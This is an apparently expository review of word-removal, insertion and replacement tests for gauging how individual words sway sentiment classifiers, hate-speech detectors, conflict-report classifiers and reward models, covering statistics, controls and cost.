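The printed formula has the opposite sign to the published results. Removing a helpful word lowers P and raises S, which makes the fraction negative. The fraction also can't exceed 1, yet the results include an importance of 104 for "masterpiece", and Li and colleagues say a negative importance means the model does better without the word. Both fit the reverse formula, [S(text without the word) − S(full text)] / S(full text), which has no upper limit and can't go below −1. The most negative score they report for their best model is −0.90. The reverse formula is therefore the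 better choice for repeating the calculation. In the invented restaurant review, if "negative" is the correct label, it gives "awful" an importance of 2.68 and "superb" −0.68.

Li and colleagues tested three networks: a simple recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence one word at a time; an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers; and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. The bidirectional model was the most accurate on whole sentences (52.6%, against 50.1% for the plain LSTM and 45.3% for the simple network) and the most sensitive to removals. Its highest-scoring words were "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44), while the top word for the simple network was "pathetic" (8.3). "Disaster" scored 3.7 in the bidirectional model and 0.02 in the simple one. Because Li and colleagues tested all the words rather than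 a chosen list, their choice of words can't explain why words of praise and blame scored highest.

The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret, because dividing by S exaggerates the effects in texts where the model was already confident. If removing a word lowers P from 0.999 to 0.90, its importance is 104, the same as the average for "masterpiece", although the model is still 90% sure of the right answer. If removing a word lowers P from 0.60 to 0.10, its importance is only 3.5. In log-odds, these effects are much closer, at 4.7 and 2.6. A few very confident predictions can therefore dominate a word's average. Li and colleagues suggest that the LSTMs' gates make them better at focusing on sentiment words. That may be right, but a network that is more confident in general would also get higher scores.

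The negative scores help find mistakes. In "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", the word "skip" had an importance of −0.83, so removing it made the bidirectional model much more confident in the correct label, positive. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in a sentence labeled negative, which calls a film flat but praises one performance. Li and colleagues found that such errors often involved irony, a concession, or a sentiment word that only described the plot. They could identify these errors because they measured each word's effect on the model's confidence in the correct label. Without correct labels, a researcher can still measure word effects but can't tell which words mislead the model.

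### A recent use on accident reports

In *AISA*, a system for planning safer highway construction, Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026) used the plain probability effect. Their classifiers take a short account of a workplace accident and assign official codes for the event, its source, the nature of the injury and the part of the body. A text-embedding model first turns the account into 768 numbers, and a small neural network for each code turns those numbers into probabilities. To explain a prediction, the program deletes each word in turn, recomputes the 768 numbers, and subtracts the new probability of the predicted code from the original one. It then highlights the words with the largest drops, using a different colour for each of the four codes, so a reader can see when one word influenced several codes.

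This use requires no changes to the embedding model, and the whole calculation can run on a local computer. Smetana and colleagues describe it as purely exploratory and illustrate it with a single accident report. They did not use a lexicon, and a sentiment lexicon would help little here, since most of the informative words are presumably ones like "ladder" and "wrist".

Their program tracks the predicted code, whether or not it is correct. The report in the example comes from a database of fatal accidents that was not used to train the classifiers. One of the researchers labelled 100 of these reports without seeing the predictions, which matched the labels for 54% of the events and 69% of the body parts. The highlighted words may therefore explain a mistake, which is useful to someone checking the system but could mislead someone who takes the highlights as the cause of the accident.

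A fall in probability is also harder to interpret with 49 possible event codes than with two. The model may have less evidence for the predicted class, or another class may have become more likely, as Zintgraf and colleagues point out about image classifiers. The raw score of the predicted class does not depend on the other classes, so checking it can help to show which of these happened.

No published study appears to have taken its candidate words from Hu and Liu's list, VADER and Empath together. The most similar study may be *LEX-EC* (2026), which tested how language models guess people's personalities from their writing. It reversed the leave-one-word-out approach by keeping function words, emotional words and a few other classes of words that reflect style, and replacing everything else with underscores. If the model's guesses still followed the same pattern, the remaining words were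 enough to produce it. This method can show that a class of words carries information, but it doesn't measure the effect of individual words such as "awful" or "superb".

### Models that return only a label

Some services return a label without probabilities. In January 2025, for example, *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* listed Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the models that did not provide them. A tester can instead ask the same question many times and estimate the probability of "negative" from the share of "negative" answers.

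This only works if the model's answers vary, which most services control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, and at 0 it picks the most probable token. At 0, the model would answer "negative" practically every time whether its probability for that answer was 0.85 or 0.55, which would hide the effect of "awful". *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a related warning from Miller, who gave the example of a true/false test where lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled its variance.

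A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers either. *GYROval* reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of one model at this setting. A one-word label should be more stable than those longer texts, where one changed token affects everything after it. But Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that short verdicts can vary too. Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers to a question was better. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on a question disagreed with the majority. All 50 verdicts were the same for about three in ten questions, but for one question 56% of one model's verdicts differed from the most common one. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement without eliminating it. The pairs of answers were deliberately close in quality, so a review full of praise would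 probably get more consistent labels, but a mixed review, like the one about superb food and awful service, might not.

It follows that comparing one answer before a removal with one answer after it reveals almost nothing about a single review. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, make this point about any edit to a prompt, and recommend collecting several answers to each version and running a permutation test. Their own test compares the meanings of longer answers, but the idea is simpler with labels. Suppose the model answers "negative" 17 times out of 20 for the full review and 11 times out of 20 without "awful":

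1. Put all 40 answers together and shuffle them.
2. Deal them into two groups of 20 and calculate the difference between the groups' shares of "negative".
3. Repeat this B times, for example 10,000.
4. Count how often the difference was at least as large as the real one, in either direction. The p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + B).

The p-value here is about 0.08, so 20 answers per version are too few to establish even the largest effect in the example at the usual 5% level. The shuffling reuses the answers the researcher already has, so no new ones need to be collected.

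With 100 answers per version and the same shares, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of "awful" would run from about 18 to 42 percentage points. For "slow", whose true effect in the example is 5 points, the interval would extend about 10 points on each side of the estimate, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the word had any effect. The researcher would need about 900 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

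Smaller samples can be good enough for other purposes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated a model's next-token probabilities this way for about three million short passages. The correlation was 0.71 with one sample per passage, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. That is encouraging for ranking many texts. With sixteen samples, however, the estimate for any one text moves in steps of six percentage points, which is more than the effect of "slow".

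Small samples also cause a problem for log-odds. If all 20 answers are "negative", the estimated probability is 1 and the log-odds are infinite. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko corrected for zero probabilities by replacing p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where K is the number of classes and N is the number of training examples. If N is instead the number of answers, 20 out of 20 becomes 21/22, or about 0.95, with two classes. The log-odds effect then depends partly on the correction, so with few answers it is safer to report the difference in probability.

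### When the same text gets a different score

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) found in *Same Text, Different Prediction* that even a classifier that returns exact probabilities can give different outputs for the same text, depending on how the computer runs it. They trained 180 small text classifiers and ran each on the same texts under different technical settings.

Padding flipped more labels than any other setting. Programs often process texts in batches and add meaningless padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. This complicates word-removal tests, because deleting a word can change the amount of padding. In the classifiers based on GPT-2, changing the padding flipped the label in about one comparison in five. These models had the padding on the left and counted positions from the start of the padding, so more padding gave every real word a new position number.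 No labels flipped in the classifiers based on BERT, which had padding on the right, or in two larger models that had already had general training, Qwen3 and ModernBERT.

Numerical precision can also affect the test. Changing the batch size never flipped a label when the model used full-precision numbers. With bf16, a format that saves memory by keeping fewer digits, the same change moved the probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points, though labels flipped mostly where two classes were nearly tied. Someone running a leave-one-word-out test could easily mistake a shift of that size for the effect of a word.

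When Kasa and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, they got exactly the same scores. A researcher with a local model can therefore avoid the problem by using full precision and running one text at a time, without padding. Scoring the full text again at the end is a useful check, since the score should be identical to the first. Users of an online service can't control its settings, but they can alternate between full and edited texts so that a change in the service doesn't affect only the edited ones.

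### From one review to many

When a local classifier runs with fixed settings, removing "awful" from a given review changes the score by the same amount every time, so no significance test is needed. The researcher needs statistics to generalize to other reviews, or when the scores are noisy.

The right tests are paired, meaning they compare each review with its own edited version. Pairing removes the variation between reviews, which is far larger than the difference made by deleting one word. The simplest paired test is the sign test. If removing "awful" lowers the score for "negative" in 30 of 40 reviews and raises it in the other 10, the test calculates the probability that 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly. This probability, the p-value, is 0.0022. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative sizes of the effects. It is usually better at detecting an effect,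 but it assumes that the effects are distributed symmetrically around their median.

The researcher can use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the corpus average. They draw 40 reviews at random from the 40, allowing repeats, calculate the average effect, and do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval. If many of the reviews are about the same few restaurants, it is better to draw restaurants at random and include all the reviews of each one, because reviews of the same restaurant tend to be similar and so contain less independent information than the same number of unrelated reviews.

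Testing many words calls for a correction. With 100 words, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/100 = 0.0005, and "awful", with its p-value of 0.0022, would fail. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among the words that pass, rather than the chance of any false finding. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which presents a method for checking explanations of language models, sets this share at 10%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.10 × 1/100, the second with 0.10 × 2/100, and so on. The largest p-value below its limit passes, along with all the smaller ones. If "awful" had the fifth-smallest p-value, its limit would be 0.005 and it would pass.

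Rare words can't pass a strict significance threshold, however large their effect. If a word occurs in five reviews and its effect has the same sign in all of them, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.06. To get below 0.0005, a word has to occur in at least 12 reviews. Dropping the rarer words before running the model saves time.

Repeating part of the study is another way to estimate how much of a result is noise. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) removed each of about 18,500 words in turn from a collection of court opinions and measured how well classifiers trained on the edited texts could predict the opinions' ideology or area of law. The researchers repeated the measurement for more than 1,100 words in each task with the opinions divided up differently, and used the results to set a "noise floor". They treated any word with a smaller effect as indistinguishable from one with no effect.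 A leave-one-word-out test does not retrain the classifier, but a researcher who tests an online model could check for noise in a similar way by repeating a few hundred removals on another day.

### Removing other words for comparison

Even a statistically significant effect may be weak evidence that a word matters to the classifier. Deleting almost any word changes a neural network's output a little, partly because the remaining sentence is odd. With enough reviews, the average effect of deleting "the" would probably differ significantly from zero. It is more informative to test whether deleting lexicon words changes the output more than deleting comparable words outside the lexicon.

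Basu and Chakraborty make this kind of comparison with sets of words. They test the words each explanation marks as important against 50 random sets of the same size from the same text. In their illustration, the model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive". When they delete every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is still 0.72. If this pair preserves the score better than 46 of the 50 random sets, its win rate is 92%.

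Comparing the results with random removals often changes the conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty also tested the steps of models' written reasoning this way, in 120 combinations of model, task and metric, and compared their method with a standard measure that has no random baseline. The two methods disagreed in 44% of cases on whether the supposedly important steps mattered. In 92% of these disagreements, the steps mattered according to the standard measure but not according to the comparison with random steps. The raw scores were high because removing any material nearly always harms the output.

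Random words are a weak comparison for a lexicon test, however, because many of them will be words like "the" and "of". Sentiment words are mostly adjectives, adverbs and verbs, and deleting any adjective might have a larger effect than deleting an article. A better control for each candidate is an unlisted word with the same part of speech, a similar frequency and preferably the same number of tokens. For "awful", that might be "wooden" or "Italian". Ideally the control comes from the same review, but short reviews may not contain a suitable word. The example about superb food has no unlisted adjective, so its controls would have to come from other reviews of about the same length.

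The researcher should read the list of controls before using it. "Tasty" is missing from Hu and Liu's list, so a program could choose it as the neutral control for "delicious". The two words would probably have similar effects, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that sentiment doesn't matter to the classifier. Checking the controls against a second lexicon, such as VADER's, would catch many of these cases.

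Controls also give an estimate of the false-alarm rate. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing edits into those that should change the output and those that shouldn't, then counting how many of each the test detects. In one of their experiments, they told models to answer a medical question in various roles. Medical roles such as doctor or nurse should make little difference, and none of the four tested had a significant effect on GPT-4, but three did on the smaller Gemma-2-9B. In a word-removal test, if 15% of the lexicon words have significant effects and so do 12% of the controls, false alarms could account for most of the lexicon results.

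### Counting the model calls

For N texts with an average of c candidates each, the basic test takes N × (1 + c) runs. One control per candidate raises this to N × (1 + 2c). If the model returns only labels, the total is multiplied by the number of answers collected per version. With 1,000 reviews and eight candidates in each, the basic test takes 9,000 runs, and controls bring it to 17,000. At 100 answers per version, that becomes 1.7 million. A model that provides probabilities needs only one run per version, which is a strong reason to choose one.

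If that isn't possible, the researcher can use more calls on the full text than on each edited version. Every comparison for a review uses the answers for the full text, so an error in them shifts all the word effects. A standard rule for comparing c treatments with one control is to give the control about √c times as many observations as each treatment. For a review with eight candidate words, that means about 280 answers for the full text if each edited version gets 100.

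The most effective way to reduce the number of calls is to measure a word's average effect across reviews, if the study doesn't need its effect in each one. Detecting the five-point effect of "slow" in one review took about 900 answers per version, or 1,800 calls. If 1,000 reviews contain the word and the average effect is also five points, getting one answer for each version of each review takes 2,000 calls and would probably detect it as well. The individual comparisons would be almost pure noise, as Rauba and colleagues warn, but most of the noise cancels in the average.

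## What have word tests shown about real classifiers and language models?

Researchers have tested how words influence recent models by removing them, inserting them or replacing them. Others have left the texts alone and checked whether certain words tend to appear where a model makes mistakes. These designs support different claims:

- Removing "awful" from a real review shows whether the classifier's decision on that review depended on the word.
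- Inserting "awful" into a review that lacked it shows whether the word can change a decision, though perhaps in a sentence that no customer would write.
- Replacing "awful" with "slow" measures the difference between the two words.
- Finding that a classifier often gets reviews with "awful" wrong shows only a correlation. Those reviews may also be shorter, angrier or more sarcastic than the rest.

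### Removing words

For the master's thesis *Evaluating the Impact of Linguistic Features in Harmful Meme Detection* (Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam), Li (2025) removed words from misogynous and sexist memes. The memes came from MAMI, which has 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and the much smaller EXIST2024, which has 1,530 and 171. Li gave two classifiers the text of each meme and a caption of its picture written by another model. One was a support vector machine (SVM), which here treated each word as a separate piece of evidence. The other was BERT, a neural network that takes a word's context into account.

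Li did not remove one word at a time but every word on a list at once. The positive and negative words came from the NRC lexicon, which also sorts words by emotion, and the offensive words from a lexicon called HurtLex. The function words were ones like "the" and "she". The table gives the classifiers' macro-F1, which is F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, in percent:

| Words removed | SVM, MAMI | BERT, MAMI | SVM, EXIST2024 | BERT, EXIST2024 |
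|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 71.4 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Positive | 67.0 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 68.6 |
| Negative | 64.2 | 68.0 | 62.1 | 69.5 |
| Offensive | 64.9 | 68.6 | 62.7 | 69.6 |
| Function | 64.5 | 66.6 | 61.3 | 68.6 |

Li concluded that these words had limited influence on whether a classifier recognized a meme as harmful. No removal lowered accuracy by more than five points, and BERT's accuracy on EXIST2024 rose whichever list Li removed. That increase is probably noise, because a single meme out of 171 changes accuracy by 0.6 points. The method of removal also mattered. Deleting the function words raised BERT's accuracy on EXIST2024 to 68.6%, but replacing them with a mask symbol lowered it to 62.7%.

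The effects are small partly because there were few words to remove. MAMI test memes contain only half a negative word on average, so removing negative words left many memes unchanged. The memes contain about nine function words on average, yet removing all of these hurt the SVM's performance slightly less than removing the negative words did. The average negative word therefore mattered much more than the average function word.

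For the SVM, Li also removed an equal number of random content words from each meme as a control. On MAMI, removing negative words lowered the score by 1.8 points, while removing random words lowered it by 0.6. For offensive words, the drops were 1.1 and 0.1 points. On EXIST2024, removing random words lowered the score slightly more than removing negative ones. But these controls are unreliable, because the thesis's appendix gives different results for most of them. For example, the control for positive words on EXIST2024 scores 67.2% in the main text and 60.9% in the appendix. If those are two random draws, chance alone can change the score by more than removing any of the lists did.

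Li's counts of removed words include the training texts, which suggests that Li retrained the classifiers on the edited memes. A retrained classifier can learn to rely on other words, so a small drop in performance would show only that a classifier can perform almost as well without negative words. The original classifier may still have relied on them heavily.

Removing all the nouns had a larger effect, lowering BERT's score on MAMI by 9.9 points and the SVM's by 4.7. But the average test meme has five nouns, ten times the number of negative words, so this comparison is weak evidence about the influence of a single noun. On EXIST2024, removing proper nouns lowered the SVM's score by 6.5 points. Li found that the part-of-speech tagger had wrongly labelled many ordinary words in capitals as proper nouns, so the test removed more words than intended.

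Negative words mattered more when the classifiers had to identify the type of misogyny. Without them, BERT's F1 for memes about violence fell from 52.2% to 40.7%. Removing only the words that the NRC lexicon links to sadness lowered the SVM's F1 for violence from 42.8% to 34.9%. In a meme that said women need "a good beating once in a while", the list for fear matched only "beating", so removing the list's words was equivalent to a leave-one-word-out test. After Li removed the word, the SVM no longer labelled the meme as violent.

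Results for the rarer types are much less reliable. On EXIST2024, removing anger words lowered the SVM's F1 for non-sexual violence from 17.4% to 8.0%, the largest drop for any emotion in that collection. But the test set has only 16 memes of this type, and the SVM would get these scores by recognizing two of them before the removal and one after.

Ye, Song and colleagues found clearer effects from masking swear words in *Profanity as a cue* (2026). They used HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, and asked four open language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters whether each sentence was hateful. They also tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, and Llama Guard 3, a language model trained for moderation. In each sentence with profanity, they replaced one swear word with a mask symbol.

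All the models then recognized fewer of the hateful sentences, and Perspective's accuracy fell the most. Accuracy on harmless sentences, such as a complaint about a late train, rose sharply, often to nearly 100%. Ye and colleagues present these changes in bar charts without exact figures.

The fall in accuracy on hateful sentences is hard to interpret because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, some of the sentences may no longer be hateful once a word is masked. This problem is probably worst for slurs, which this group of sentences seems to include, although the rows in the printed selection rules appear to be mixed up. The result for harmless sentences is easier to trust. A complaint about a train is not hateful with or without the swear word, so if masking that word changes the model's answer, the model was reacting to the profanity.

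Asking the models to reason before answering often reduced the damage from masking in the hateful sentences, but it also made them less accurate on harmless sentences that still contained their swear words. The prompt may partly explain this drop, since it had the models check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful.

### Inserting words

Ye and colleagues also ran the reverse test, adding a general swear word to the end of sentences that had none. The models then misclassified many more harmless sentences as hateful, and the larger models were affected more than the smaller ones. Llama Guard 3 was affected less than the general-purpose models.

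Adding the swear word to hateful sentences made little difference to the language models' labels. It may still have made the models more confident that a sentence was hateful, but the test recorded only labels.

In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) inserted words of condemnation into short reports of political violence in Cameroon and Nigeria. The reports came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and six models sorted them into six categories, including battles and violence against civilians. Four were general-purpose language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Muki and Owolabi had trained the other two on 81,104 African events from the same database. For the word tests, they chose reports that seemed to belong clearly to one category.

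They also made neutral changes, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" or "said" with "stated", to find out how often a trivial edit flips a label. The table pools the results for all six models:

| Country | Edit | Labels flipped | Flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | Neutral changes | 11 of 90 | 12.2% | 6.3–20.8% |
| Cameroon | "violating human rights" | 4 of 6 | 66.7% | 22.3–95.7% |
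| Cameroon | "brutally" | 11 of 42 | 26.2% | 13.9–42.0% |
| Cameroon | "unprovoked" | 19 of 114 | 16.7% | 10.3–24.8% |
| Cameroon | "using excessive force" | 17 of 114 | 14.9% | 8.9–22.8% |
| Nigeria | Neutral changes | 5 of 114 | 4.4% | 1.4–9.9% |
| Nigeria | "unprovoked" | 24 of 114 | 21.1% | 14.0–29.7% |
| Nigeria | "using excessive force" | 22 of 114 | 19.3% | 12.5–27.7% |
| Nigeria | "State-run media reported that" | 9 of 114 | 7.9% | 3.7–14.5% |

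Muki and Owolabi highlight the 66.7% figure in their abstract, but it is based on six cases. They tested six models, and the number of cases for each phrase is a multiple of six, so these are probably the six models' answers to a single report. The p-value of 0.005 is valid only if the answers are independent, which is doubtful because one of the models is a retrained version of another. It is also above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0031 for the 16 words and phrases they list for Cameroon. Their "confidence shift" of 54.44 points for the phrase adds no evidence, because it is just the flip rate minus the neutral rate.

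The results from Nigeria are much stronger. Both phrases of condemnation have p-values below 0.001, with 114 cases each. Most of the neutral changes swap one word for another, so they don't rule out that any added phrase would change the models' labels. "State-run media reported that" is a better comparison because it also adds words to the report. It flipped 9 labels, while "unprovoked" flipped 24, so the condemnation itself seems to matter.

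Muki and Owolabi found that the phrases had significant effects in Nigeria but not in Cameroon, and conclude that the models respond to them differently in the two countries. The difference in significance is weak evidence for this. "Unprovoked" flipped 24 of 114 labels in Nigeria and 19 of 114 in Cameroon. The neutral rates differ more, at 4.4% in Nigeria and 12.2% in Cameroon, and a higher neutral rate makes any phrase's effect harder to detect.

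The models differed more than the pooled results show. In Nigeria, condemnation flipped 13 of 38 labels for OLMo 2 7B and 10 of 38 for Mistral 7B, both general-purpose models, but only 3 of 38 for AfroConfliBERT, one of the models trained on conflict reports. AfroConfliBERT also started out more accurate, classifying 97% of the Nigerian events correctly, compared with 65% to 79% for the general-purpose models. Muki and Owolabi tested AfroConfliBERT only on reports from the database it was trained on, so it may be less stable on newspaper articles.

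The inserted phrases influence the models, but it is debatable whether the resulting label flips are mistakes. Muki and Owolabi argue that the phrases leave the facts of an event unchanged, and the general-purpose models rarely mentioned the inserted words when asked to explain a new label. But if soldiers shot someone while "violating human rights", the victim is more likely to have been a civilian, which would make the event violence against civilians rather than a battle. A careful human reader might therefore change the label too.

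### Replacing words

The result of replacing a word depends on the replacement as well as the original word. Ye and colleagues repeated their masking test with a tag that marked the missing word as a profanity without identifying it. Accuracy on hateful sentences fell much less than with the mask symbol, and in some cases it rose slightly. The models therefore seem to respond more to the presence of a profanity than to the particular word. Testing with the mask symbol alone could not have separated these two effects, because it hides both.

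Muki and Owolabi replaced verbs in some reports. In Nigeria, replacing the original verb with "executed" flipped 14.8% of 54 labels, compared with 4.4% for neutral changes (p = 0.028). "Executed" suggests a helpless victim, so this edit also changes what the report says. In Cameroon, "engaged" flipped three of only six labels.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested every token in the vocabularies of reward models, which developers use to train language models. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Although it is not a classifier, a single word can raise or lower its output in the same way.

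Researchers asked ten open reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The smallest model gave "love" a score of 4.34 and "Hitler" −9.50. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

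To see whether the scores followed sentiment, Christian and colleagues compared them with AFINN and with Hu and Liu's list, which they call Bing. Positive words scored higher than negative ones on both lists. In eight of the ten models, one extra point on AFINN's scale raised the reward score more among positive words than among negative words.

When Christian and colleagues asked for the "worst thing ever" instead, negative words scored higher than positive ones. On average, the models also distinguished more finely among negative words, although only five of the ten did so individually. The scores therefore reflect how well a word such as "love" answers the question, not simply a bonus for positive words.

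However, tokens' scores as the best thing and as the worst thing were not exact opposites. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "sonder", a recently invented word for the realization that strangers have lives as rich as one's own. A word's sentiment label cannot explain high scores on both questions.

Only the answer changes in each of these comparisons, so the difference between two scores is the causal effect of replacing one answer with the other. The link between the scores and the lexicons is weaker evidence that sentiment affects the scores, because positive and negative words may differ in other ways. For example, positive words may be more common, and Christian and colleagues found that common words tended to score higher. After they accounted for sentiment, common words still tended to score higher in five models for the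 "greatest" question and eight for the "worst".

One model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 in all, as an answer to a request for the greatest thing ever, and "homosexuals" got the second-lowest score. A test limited to a list of sentiment words would probably have missed this. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately often in the answers that people rejected when producing the training data.

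### Words that go along with errors

In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) asked five language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, to label 7,323 tweets and 12,748 Reddit comments as positive, negative or neutral. They did not edit the texts, all of which human annotators had already marked as neutral.

The models often labelled text as positive or negative when annotators had judged it neutral. Across models, this error rate ranged from 62.5% to 90.2% on the neutral tweets and from 71.6% to 91.3% on the neutral Reddit comments. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" as negative, although the sentence contains no gloomy word. RoBERTa, a smaller model, made this error on only 27.3% of the tweets after training on similar ones. Its error rate rose to 57.2% on the Reddit comments, so the benefit of the training only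 partly carried over.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the models associate certain kinds of words with a feeling and ignore the tone of the text. To look for such associations, they used 24 categories from LIWC, the psychologists' dictionary, such as family, work and money. The calculation for each category had four steps:

1. Score each text by the percentage of its words that belong to the category, leaving out texts that have none.
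2. Sort the texts into groups with similar scores.
3. Calculate the model's error rate in each group and assign it to every text in the group.
4. Calculate the correlation between the texts' scores and these error rates.

Many of the correlations were strong. For example, leisure words correlated at 0.74 with Gemma's tendency to label neutral tweets as positive, and work words correlated at 0.77 with DeepSeek's tendency to label neutral comments as negative. The direction was usually the same for tweets and comments, but religious words, for example, went with more negative errors by Gemma on the tweets and fewer on the comments.

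These correlations are a poor guide to the size of any effect. The calculation uses the error rates of groups, which averages out most of the variation between individual texts. If the error rate rose steadily from 60% to 65% as the share of work words increased, the correlation would be close to 1, even though the texts with the highest share had only five more errors per hundred than those with the lowest.

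Text length may also explain part of the pattern. A single work word makes up 20% of a five-word comment but 5% of a 20-word comment, so the texts with the highest scores tend to be short. Short texts give a model less context and may cause more errors whatever words they contain. Leaving out the texts with no work words also removes the most natural comparison.

Chen and colleagues say that their results do not establish causation. Replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" in the same sentences would test more directly whether the model associates Mondays with misery.

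Ye and colleagues made a similar comparison with unedited texts from REACT, a multilingual collection of hateful and harmless writing about several social groups. Without any examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B recognized 81% of the hateful texts with profanity and 57% of those without it. Perspective recognized 60% and 13%. This fits the results of the masking test, but people who swear may also express their hatred more openly in other ways, so only the edited sentences can separate the effect of the swear word from that of the rest of the text.

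The unedited texts are still useful for checking whether a result holds elsewhere. Llama Guard 3 was the best model on HateCheck's harmless sentences with profanity, but on the REACT texts of the same kind it was right only 77% of the time, compared with 92% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### How much influence do listed words have?

The tests with inserted phrases in Nigeria give the clearest estimate. "Unprovoked" raised the flip rate by about 17 percentage points over neutral changes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 25 points. "Using excessive force" raised it by 15 points. The true uncertainty is larger, since the 114 cases for each phrase are probably six models' answers to the same 19 reports. Compared with an inserted mention of state media rather than neutral changes, the increases are 13 and 11 points. Muki and Owolabi did not take their phrases from a lexicon, but "excessive"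 is on Hu and Liu's negative list.

The best estimate of the effect of removing whole lists of words comes from Li's SVM on MAMI. Removing the negative or offensive words lowered F1 by about one point more than removing random words. The effect was larger for particular types of harm, reaching 11.5 points for BERT on violent memes, but Li ran no random control for BERT.

The edits to swear words also show causal influence, which seems to be large in harmless sentences, though there are no exact figures. Replacing one answer with another causes the reward models' scores to change, but the direction of the change depends on the question, so no single number describes the influence of a positive word. The correlations with errors on neutral texts don't provide an estimate of causal influence.

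None of these researchers measured how much removing one lexicon word from an ordinary text changes a current model's score on average, compared with removing a similar word that is not in the lexicon.

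## Which influential words does a sentiment lexicon miss?

A test that removes only words from a lexicon can't show that any other word matters. In the invented review of superb food and awful service, removing "but" lowered the probability of "negative" by 15 points, a bigger change than removing "superb" or "slow" made. The researcher had added "but" to the table by hand. With Hu and Liu's list alone, the table would have listed only "awful", "superb" and "slow", with no indication that a more influential word was missing.

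Readers can easily mistake a word missing from the lexicon for a word without influence. Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting what share of the words they tested. That share would be three out of eleven in that review, and 4% in a 200-word review with eight listed words.

### Negators and connectives

Sentiment lexicons predictably omit "not" and "but", because their makers look for words that express a feeling by themselves. Hu and Liu's list has neither word, and VADER handles both with rules instead of scoring them. Yet such words are common. *Polarity in the Classroom* (2021) describes a program that grades the tone of students' reviews of each other's work, and reports that just over 47% of the reviews contained a negating word. The program also counts some words that are negative in themselves, such as "missing", as negating words, so the share with a plain "not" or "no" is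 probably lower.

Negators also strongly affect human readers. In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017), most negators lowered people's ratings of positive words by 0.8 to 1.0 points on a scale from −1 to 1. According to *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, negators tend to turn positive words negative but only make negative words less negative. A classifier trained on human labels has probably learned some of these effects, and a test that never removes "not" would miss them.

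This gap is easy to close, because English has few such words and a researcher can list them in an afternoon. The student-review program already has a list of words that end the effect of a negation, including "but", "although", "however" and "nevertheless". Testing these words, along with negators and words of degree such as "too" and "hardly", might add a handful of runs per review.

### Nouns and names

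Nouns are harder to cover because there are so many of them. "We waited an hour and found a hair in the soup" is a damning review, but none of its words are on Hu and Liu's list. The test therefore has no candidate words to remove, and the review doesn't count toward any word's average. The results describe only the reviews that contain listed words, which are the ones where a lexicon works best.

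Names and words for groups of people can also be influential, as "spielberg" was in the film-review classifier and "homosexuals" was in the reward model. Lists that researchers write themselves can miss influential words too. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) scored 71,583 words by how much they shifted a language model's internal state, and none of the ten with the largest effect was on the researchers' own list of 99.

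Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced nouns with placeholders such as "X1" to find out how much language models depend on them. They used three sets of questions about cause and effect: CRASS, e-CARE and CLadder. In CRASS and e-CARE, they replaced every noun but kept the verbs, adjectives, connectives and function words. In CLadder, they replaced only variable names, such as "smoking" and "cancer". The table gives the average accuracy of nine large models. The CLadder figures are for questions about the effect of an intervention, such as whether smoking raises the chance of cancer.

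| Questions | Words replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS | All nouns | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | All nouns | 81.1% | 63.0% |
| CLadder | Variable names | 64.2% | 57.5% |

A sentiment lexicon consists largely of adjectives and verbs, so a test based on one would have left most of these influential words in place. But we can learn little about any single noun from the two large drops, because Yu and Zhou replaced all the nouns at once. Replacing them may also have made many of the questions impossible to answer. For example, a model asked what would have happened had someone touched the stove has to guess if it reads "X2" instead of "stove".

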